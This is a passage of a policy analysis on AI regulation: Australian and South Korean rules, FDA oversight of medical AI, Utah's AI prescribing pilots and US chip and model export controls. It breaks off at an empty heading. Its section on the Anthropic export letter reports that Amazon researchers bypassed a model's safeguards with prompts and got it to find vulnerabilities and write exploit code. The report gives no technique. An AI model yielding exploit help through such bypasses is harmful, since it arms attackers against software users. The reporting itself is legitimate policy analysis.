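These rules differ from the guardrails ministers dropped, which mainly covered high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. None of the ten guardrails required anyone to tell the government about an incident, so OpenAI might still have stayed silent for three months even if they had been law in June. The November duties apply to the companies that build the most advanced models, all of them foreign, and do little for someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system.

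OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI had just apologised for the breach and already had reporting duties in California and the EU, so it was giving up little. The inquiry went further and asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting developers train them in Australia. The early-access condition suggests that a country with land, energy and close intelligence ties to Washington can attach conditions to what developers want from it, a source of bargaining power that Britain's ministers have been reluctant to use.

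Local technology companies told senators that Australia should build its own AI instead of relying on American developers (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). They had a commercial interest in the argument, since they wanted the government to buy from them even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. The inquiry's final report in November partly adopted their position, recommending that some computing capacity be reserved for domestic use (Telecompaper, *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). None of its recommendations is law yet (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). The government has not set the size of the penalties or a date for its own bill, which leaves developers time to lobby on both.

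The institute may also struggle to find staff for its new job. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified to test the models would come from, and A$30 million will not hire many of them.

### What South Korea's law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry, with support for data centres, training data and start-ups, and the rest regulates the industry. The Act leaves many details to a presidential decree, which the science ministry drafted.

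| What the Act covers | Main duties | What the ministry thought it covered at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output | Many consumer services |
| High-impact AI, which could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health, energy, hiring and lending | Manage risks, explain results where possible, keep human oversight and keep records | Little beyond cars that drive themselves without human help |
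| The most advanced models, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to incidents | No model in the world |

The last row can be correct even though outside researchers had estimated that a few American models already exceeded 10²⁶ operations, because computing power is only one of the decree's conditions. The ministry also considers how advanced a model is and how seriously it could affect people. These extra conditions give officials more discretion than California's threshold does, and give companies more points to dispute.

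The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, or roughly one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. The ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or defying an official order. So if a hospital's AI supplier neglects its risk management, the ministry must first investigate and order it to improve, and can fine the supplier only if it disobeys. The ministry can also order a company to suspend the offending conduct, which matters far more to a large company than the fine.

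The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It also said it would investigate companies during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights.

### Who got what in the decree

Start-ups wanted more time and clearer definitions. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, an industry support group, only 2 percent had a formal plan for complying. Earlier that year Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker, had proposed suspending the regulatory duties for three years. The National Assembly did not suspend them, and the ministry's grace period was a compromise that gave start-ups relief from fines but left the duties in force.

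Large domestic companies, including Naver and Kakao, shared the complaint about vague definitions. They also feared that the ministry would enforce the law against them but not against companies in California. The Act partly addresses this concern by requiring large foreign providers to appoint a representative in South Korea. Under the decree, the requirement applies to companies with more than 1 trillion won in annual revenue, more than 10 billion won in sales of AI services, or at least a million daily users in the country.

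American trade groups argued that computing power is a poor guide to danger and that a system's developer and the business using it should have separate duties. The ministry kept the computing threshold but moved partway towards their second position. A business that uses a high-impact system without significantly changing it can rely on the developer's compliance. Korean hospitals and banks also benefit from that rule, so it is hard to attribute it to the American groups.

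The ministry's September 2025 draft already contained the 10²⁶ threshold, so comments on that draft cannot explain it, though companies may have influenced it earlier. The United States was also pressing South Korea over its digital rules, and in a trade statement that November South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies. That pressure gave the ministry a reason to be lenient with foreign developers, but the grace period also covers Korean companies and looks designed mainly for them.

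Civil society groups got less of what they wanted than companies did. They objected that the Act, unlike the EU's, bans no uses of AI, and that it does more for the businesses that buy AI systems than for the people those systems are used to judge. The National Human Rights Commission also criticised the decree's definitions. The companies' requests for more time were easy to grant, whereas addressing these complaints would have required a different statute.

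### A regulator that funds the models

The science ministry also pays for some of the models it regulates. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build national models that would come close to the best foreign ones. The programme was worth about 530 billion won, much of it in computing power and data. If the ministry fined one of these teams, it would be penalising a company it had chosen to represent the country.

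South Korea's AI companies also have personal links to the government. Bae Kyung-hoon ran LG AI Research before he became science minister in July 2025, and Ha Jung-woo left Naver to become the president's senior adviser on AI. These links did not guarantee favours. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver's team at the first review, partly because its model relied on a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. LG's team went through. The ministry seems willing to be strict about whether a model is truly Korean, but that is a matter of industrial policy, and we can infer little from it about how strictly the ministry would treat an unsafe model.

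Estimates of training compute give little support to the idea that officials set the computing threshold high to protect these models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. SK Telecom's A.X K1 uses about 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters at a time, so even training it on 20 trillion tokens would have taken only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a twenty-fifth of the Korean threshold and less than half of the EU's, so the stricter EU threshold would not have covered it either. The higher threshold could still matter for a much larger Korean model in future.

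In the law's first months, the ministry advised companies more than it enforced the rules. It opened a help desk for them, and with fines suspended until at least January 2027 and most investigations on hold, there are few cases from which to judge the law. The labelling rules affected the most businesses. The duties for the most advanced models did not cover any existing model when they took effect.

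### Do domestic developers explain the difference?

The idea that a government with AI companies of its own will avoid binding rules fits South Korea and Australia better than it first appears. South Korea passed a law despite having such companies, while Australia, which had none at the frontier, dropped its plans for binding rules. But South Korea's law has a tiny fine and a long grace period, and it combines regulation with support for the industry, which is roughly what a government might choose if it wanted public trust in AI without slowing its own developers. In Australia, the hope of attracting data centres gave ministers some of the same caution that national champions gave France and Germany. When Australia did return to strict rules, it aimed them at foreign developers.

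Two cases cannot establish that companies influenced the choice of instrument, because the countries differ in too many other ways. South Korea often uses "basic acts" to set national policy for an industry, so a statute was a more natural choice there than in Australia, where regulators already had broad consumer and safety laws. South Korea's National Assembly also voted in December 2024, before the Trump administration began to press allies over their digital rules, while Australia decided a year later. Either difference could explain the choice of instrument even if companies had no influence.

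Australia's own history also counts against the explanation. The country had no frontier developer when it proposed the guardrails in September 2024, when it shelved them in December 2025, or when it proposed a regulator in November 2026. Because this stayed the same throughout, it cannot explain why the government changed its mind twice.

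## Medical AI and the US Food and Drug Administration

Australia and Britain leave much of AI to sector regulators, and the FDA is among the most powerful regulators of that kind. Unlike CAISSI, it can keep a medical device off the market until the maker supplies evidence, and it can act against a company that sells one without permission. Its device review cost $683 million in fiscal 2025 and supported about 2,000 full-time posts, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, while CAISSI gets $10 million a year. But companies pay for most of that review, and the agency's leaders can decide not to use its powers.

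### How an AI device reaches the market

Nearly all AI devices take a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. If a program that marks possible tumours on lung scans is already on the market, a rival can compare its own program with that one instead of proving safety and effectiveness from scratch. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through a process called De Novo if its risks are manageable, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. In fiscal 2025 companies filed 4,151 submissions under 510(k) and 69 De Novo requests, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

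The 510(k) route does not require the maker to test the device on patients and track the results. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so small differences can add up over several generations. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI devices, according to AdvaMed, the device industry's main trade group.

Software keeps changing after it goes on sale, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. A company can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024. In the original application, the company lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. For example, it might retrain the lung program on scans from more hospitals, but it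 could not use the plan to start diagnosing heart disease. Patients get improvements sooner, and the agency relies on the company to run its own tests properly.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises on medical care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
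2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis can fall on either side of the line, depending on its design and its users.

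| What the chatbot does | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with the guidelines behind it | Not a device | Meets all four conditions |
| Gives a doctor one diagnosis, because the alternatives are highly improbable | FDA does not enforce the device rules | Fails the third condition, but the agency has chosen to overlook this |
| Assesses a photograph of a mole | Device | Analyses a medical image |
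| Warns an emergency doctor of a possible stroke | Device | The doctor has no time to check the basis |
| Gives the diagnosis to a patient | Device | The user is not a health professional |

The fourth condition is difficult for a chatbot built on a large language model to meet. Under the guidance, the maker should describe the data and methods behind a recommendation, and the leniency for single diagnoses does not cover software whose information nobody can trace to accepted sources. A chatbot that looks up published guidelines and cites them is much more likely to qualify than one that answers from what it learned in training.

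Whether the law treats a product as a medical device also depends on what its maker intends. A developer that sells a general-purpose assistant and tells users not to treat it as a doctor can argue that the assistant is not a medical device, even though many people ask it about their symptoms.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported that approach but warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted the FDA to hold developers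 responsible for how the devices perform. These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding blame, but their argument that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools also raises doubts about the existing exemption, which relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

### The guidance of January 2026

The FDA's earlier guidance on decision support, from September 2022, had angered parts of the industry. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers and device manufacturers, petitioned the agency to withdraw it. According to MedTech Dive, the coalition's main requests included that software be allowed to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment without being classified as a device, and that urgency alone not make it one. In July 2025 an association of health-record vendors complained of "a chilling effect" on investment, according to HLTH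 (2025).

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 text and also revised its guidance on general wellness products, such as fitness trackers.

| Subject | Earlier position | January 2026 | What companies wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a doctor one recommendation | Device | FDA does not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate | No regulation as a device |
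| Advice for urgent decisions | Device | Device | No automatic regulation as a device |
| Blood pressure estimates from a wearable | Device, according to a 2025 warning letter to the company WHOOP | Can be a wellness product if the maker avoids medical claims and meets other conditions | WHOOP sold its feature as a wellness product |

The FDA also dropped a statement that any risk score for a specific disease made software a device. For instance, it now does not regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it still regulates one that predicts an event within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) add in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that developers can now describe their algorithms in more general terms, which helps those with trade secrets to protect.

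These changes match several company requests, but others also objected to the 2022 text. The statute refers to "recommendations" and does not say that software must offer a list. McCarty (2023) reports in *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* that a law professor at the University of Florida also petitioned for the guidance to be withdrawn. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who later joined a venture capital firm, argued that the agency's approach could conflict with what Congress intended. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that the 2022 guidance had narrowed the FDA's earlier leniency towards low-risk software. The 2026 text therefore partly restores an older policy.

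The administration's dislike of regulation explains the timing of the changes better than company pressure does. Commissioner Marty Makary announced the guidance in a video and said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", which was the administration's general aim. The FDA did not ask for public comments first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for such substantial changes. The companies' complaints were already on file, whereas anyone who liked the 2022 rules had no particular reason to write in, so company pressure probably influenced which clauses changed.

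It is less clear that patients lost. Hospitals use the software and can face lawsuits when it fails. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), the American Hospital Association supported the leniency on single recommendations, which the agency can currently withdraw, and asked the FDA to make it permanent. But Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers for device companies, question whether the FDA put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that hasn't been properly validated could mislead a doctor. In the guidance, the FDA itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, and a doctor who gets only one recommendation has less to compare it with.

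The wellness changes are more clearly flawed, because a wristband may now tell its owner that seeing a doctor could help but may not say that the reading is abnormal or name a possible condition. The hospital association pointed out that neither the patient nor the doctor would know what to do with such a message. The new text did correct one unfairness. The FDA had often told small companies that asked for advice that their products were devices, while large technology companies sold similar products without review.

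### Who pays for device review

Since fiscal 2003, device makers have paid the FDA fees that help fund its reviews. Fees covered 16 percent of the cost in 2006 and 35 percent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA Medical Device User Fee Program*. The share fell to 44 percent in 2023, when the agency spent much more public money on reviews, then rose to 60 percent by 2025.

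The FDA and the industry renegotiate the terms every five years. For the 2028–2032 agreement, the agency negotiated with industry representatives and consulted patients, doctors and academics in parallel. The draft would raise about $580 million a year, MedTech Dive reports. At a public meeting in August 2026, AdvaMed said it "strongly supports" the deal, while patient groups wanted more attention to safety after devices go on sale. Congress must pass the legislation by the end of September 2027. It can change the terms, but lawmakers know that a long dispute could interrupt most device-review funding.

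Critics have reason to worry about what the agreement rewards. Many of the targets the FDA promises to meet are for how quickly it responds to companies. Under the current deal, it could collect an extra $17 million in 2025 because it had met a 2023 goal for giving companies written feedback before they applied. It gets no comparable reward for spotting a dangerous device. Drug research adds to the concern. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Device reviews have different deadlines and standards, so the finding may not apply to them.

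There are also good reasons to doubt that fees buy approval. A company pays whether or not the FDA clears its product, the money goes into a common pool, and about two-thirds of it comes from annual registration fees rather than applications. The fees also pay for reviewers, without whom the agency would have less time for each device. The most important weakness in the evidence for AI devices is that 510(k) does not require tests on patients, and this comes from a law Congress passed in 1976, long before there were any fees. The industry's role in negotiations with the FDA more plausibly affects the agency's priorities, for example by putting faster review before sale ahead of monitoring afterwards.

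### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for all 510(k) devices.

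The researchers then checked whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, on existing patient data or in a forward-looking trial. Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for recalled devices with it. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

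The difference by ownership was larger. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls and 99 percent of the recalled units. Among recalled devices, 40 percent of those from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78 percent of those from established public companies and 97 percent of those from smaller public ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch devices too early, but say the idea needs further study.

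Sales might explain much of the gap instead. A device used in a thousand hospitals has more users who could notice a fault than one used in ten, and the study did not adjust for the number of units sold. The estimate for public companies is also imprecise because only 60 devices were recalled. Their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 14.6. Some public summaries may omit validation that companies did carry out. A recall does not prove that anyone came to harm, and the count excludes software fixes that companies did not label as recalls.

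Lee and colleagues propose either requiring trials before clearance or having clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Requiring trials for all 950 devices would have delayed the 890 that had no recall, some of which presumably helped patients during the time the trials would have taken. Expiring clearances would preserve most of that benefit and still produce the evidence, provided that the FDA was willing to withdraw a popular product if its maker did not supply the data.

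### Utah's prescribing pilots

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends some rules for a company for a limited time, under agreed conditions, and monitors the results. In January 2026 Utah used one to let an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions originally written by a doctor for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. In October the state let a second company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

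| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews existing prescriptions | Issues new acne prescriptions |
| A physician approves each one | First 250 in each class of drug | First 100 |
| Next stage | A random sample of about 10 percent | Physician reviews each decision afterwards, up to the 500th |
| Final stage | Same sampling continues | A weekly sample |

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* is the source for the Doctronic figures and reports that a renewal costs $4. The early reviews would catch frequent mistakes but not rare, serious ones. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (3 divided by 250, a standard rule for 95 percent confidence). For 100 prescriptions with no errors, the upper limit is 3 percent. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's own claim that its system matches physicians'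 treatment plans 99 percent of the time, but this figure does not measure how serious the mismatches were.

The state's AI office, which runs the sandbox, belongs to the Department of Commerce. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live, and in April it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to change the dose or notice a side effect, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override safety. All eleven board members are physicians or physician assistants, whose professions could lose work to such a system, so Stigler's theory would predict both their opposition and the company's enthusiasm. But the objection about side effects is medical, and the state could easily have heard it before the launch.

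The main benefit for patients is uninterrupted treatment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a clinic to reply is also at risk, and busy clinics do not always reassess patients before renewing prescriptions. In May, Utah considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the pilot with the information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison is fairer than one with an ideal appointment. It supports renewing familiar drugs for stable patients more strongly than it supports issuing new prescriptions, for which no doctor has yet examined the patient and chosen the treatment.

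Utah can waive only its own rules. States license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, and software that prescribes seems to fall under both. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. If courts agreed with them, companies could choose the state with the most lenient terms, and a sandbox designed for a 12-month experiment could become their normal route to market.

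## US export controls on chips and models

Like the FDA, the Commerce Department can require companies to get its permission before a sale. This power covers exports of products with both military and civilian uses, and the department can apply it to a single company by letter. In 2025 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling a chip to China, then reversed the decision within months. In June 2026 another letter forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide.

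### How a licence requirement works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need a licence for which destinations. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications, and BIS grants or refuses them. BIS also sets the policy for judging applications. Nearly all fail under a "presumption of denial", but exporters have a real chance under "case-by-case" review. BIS can therefore reopen a market by changing the review policy, without repealing the licence requirement or needing a vote in Congress.

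BIS can act quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which it uses to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular product. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July 2026 that such letters do not require formal sign-off from the other departments. Speed matters because a foreign buyer who saw a ban coming could stockpile. But there is no public draft or comments to compare with the final text, and outsiders may learn of a letter only if the company tells them or somebody leaks it.

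### Nvidia's way back into China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the limits. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, and the company warned investors that the requirement could cost it $5.5 billion. Days earlier, NPR had reported that officials had shelved the requirement after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at President Trump's Florida club. If the report was right, officials reversed that decision in less than a week.

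Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia announced that officials had promised to license the H20. In August Trump told reporters he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and Huang had bargained him down to 15. AMD, a smaller rival, got the same terms for a similar chip.

Nvidia's access to the president is unusually well documented. But Washington was also negotiating with Beijing over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 licences as part of that trade deal. Even if the government had never heard from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it might have lifted the H20 ban in exchange for the magnets, though it would have had less reason to think of taking a share of Nvidia's revenue.

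The H200, a much more powerful chip, followed a similar path. Trump met President Xi Jinping in October 2025 and announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) mentions the meeting and months of lobbying by Huang. On 15 January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

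To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. On their reported specifications, the H20 scores about 2,400 (296 × 8) and the H200 about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). By the government's measure, the H200, which Trump approved in December, is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which his officials had restricted in April.

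Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. An H200 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, three times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argued that refusing to sell to China would harm the United States. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Engineers write software for the chips they have, so while Chinese engineers use Nvidia's chips and programming tools, switching to another supplier is expensive, and some of what they build also helps Nvidia's other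 customers. A ban would remove Huawei's strongest competitor from its large home market, and Huawei could spend the profits on developing better chips to sell abroad.

Anthropic and many security specialists reply that Chinese developers mainly lack computing power, so each chip sold helps them catch up now, while the dependence that sales are supposed to create may never develop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains commercially if they lack chips, just as Nvidia gains from selling to them.

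Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Chinese officials apparently agree with Huang that buying from Nvidia creates dependence, but because they limit purchases for that reason, Nvidia cannot count on sales to keep China dependent. Chinese companies also want more computing power than they can get, which supports Anthropic's side. Huang's argument works better for weaker chips that would compete with Huawei's without adding much to China's existing capabilities.

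### A government with a share in the sales

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so it was legally doubtful that the government could take a direct share of Nvidia's export revenue. The H200 arrangement avoids the problem by taxing imports instead. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, Nvidia brings them into the United States, the government collects a 25 percent tariff, and the chips then go to China.

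Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If customs officials valued them at the sale price, the tariff came to about $600 million, twice the $301 million BIS wants for a year of enforcement.

Unlike the FDA's review fees, the chip tariff brings in money only if the government grants the licence, which gives it a commercial interest in approving the sale. A company has less need to win over officials who already benefit from the sale. The revenue is tiny beside the federal budget, though, and probably mattered more as a political argument, since it let Trump present a security concession as a profitable deal.

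The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. He may have been responding to Nvidia, to the president's wish for good relations with Xi, or to both. BIS also added no companies to its export blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to the think tank CSIS. A trade truce explains that pause better than Nvidia's lobbying does, because the blacklist covers many industries.

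### The tighter rules of late 2026

Chinese companies could also get computing power outside China. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's controls on where advanced chips could go, which left it unclear whether the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms needed licences. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached these subsidiaries, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. Other Chinese firms rented chips over the internet from data centres in Southeast Asia, which the rules on shipping hardware did not prevent.

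| Transaction | Rule in early December 2026 | Date of the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, to China | Not allowed | Restrictions began in 2022 |
| Selling H200s to approved companies in China | Case-by-case licence and a 25 percent tariff | January 2026 |
| Selling advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere else | Licence required | BIS clarified this on 31 May 2026 |
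| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Additional licence requirements | 16 November 2026 |
| Renting chips to Chinese customers from abroad | The data centre must identify the end users | 16 November 2026 |

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the May guidance let data centres keep using chips they already had. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Tang (2026) reports that the November rule came days after Huang resigned as chief executive. Tang writes that the resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

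The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and that Commerce had obstructed it. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026)). The dispute makes it hard to say that Nvidia had captured the government, although one department may have been much more receptive to the company than the others. It also weakens the case that revenue drove the policy, since the tariff money goes to the Treasury, which pressed for tighter rules.

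On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. She gave no reason. With 600,000 chips already stuck in Hong Kong, Beijing's restrictions may have done as much as Washington's to stop the sales.

Nvidia has fought bills that would put chip controls into law. In 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers added the AI Overwatch Act to the next defence bill in July 2026, and that by September Nvidia and AMD were urging the White House to have it removed or softened. The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*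 (Faisal, 2026).

Huang appeared before congressional committees in early December. Criticism of him and of Nvidia's compliance with export law persuaded lawmakers to back the export-control package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the defence bill now includes language from the Overwatch Act and two related bills. Besides reducing Nvidia's sales, a statutory ban would take the decision away from the president, whom Huang had persuaded before.

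### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on voluntary review, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners, who used it to defend their software. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal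 and civil penalties" and cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models.

Although the letter did not order a shutdown for Americans, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law as a licensing system.

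Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The second power fits poorly with a ban that also covered Canadians and Britons.

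It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a danger Anthropic has warned about. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal framework at least plausible, because instructions for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the theory that remote access is an export remains largely untested.

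The Commerce Department's treatment of chips makes its reading of the law look selective. Chinese companies had rented Nvidia chips over the internet for years, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to cover remote access because existing law did not seem to. Commerce resisted acting on rented chips for months, according to Bessent, but treated remote use of Anthropic's models as an export within three days of their release. Officials might argue that a model that finds unknown software flaws is a more immediate danger than a rented chip, which would justify acting faster but would not change the legal meaning of an export.

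### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks said the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

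Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release beforehand. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

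Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim. The government never published its evidence. Kessler told the House hearing that the department had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI, its testing body, was responsible for the assessment work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see what in CAISI's assessment justified a worldwide licence requirement.

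Amazon appears to have offered the government its expertise, though its motive is not obvious. Axios reported that Amazon took its concerns to Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money if Anthropic lost customers, and is unlikely to have been trying to hurt a rival. But a government that learns about a model's flaws from another company has to rely on that company's account when it most needs an assessment of its own.

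### What Anthropic gave to restore access

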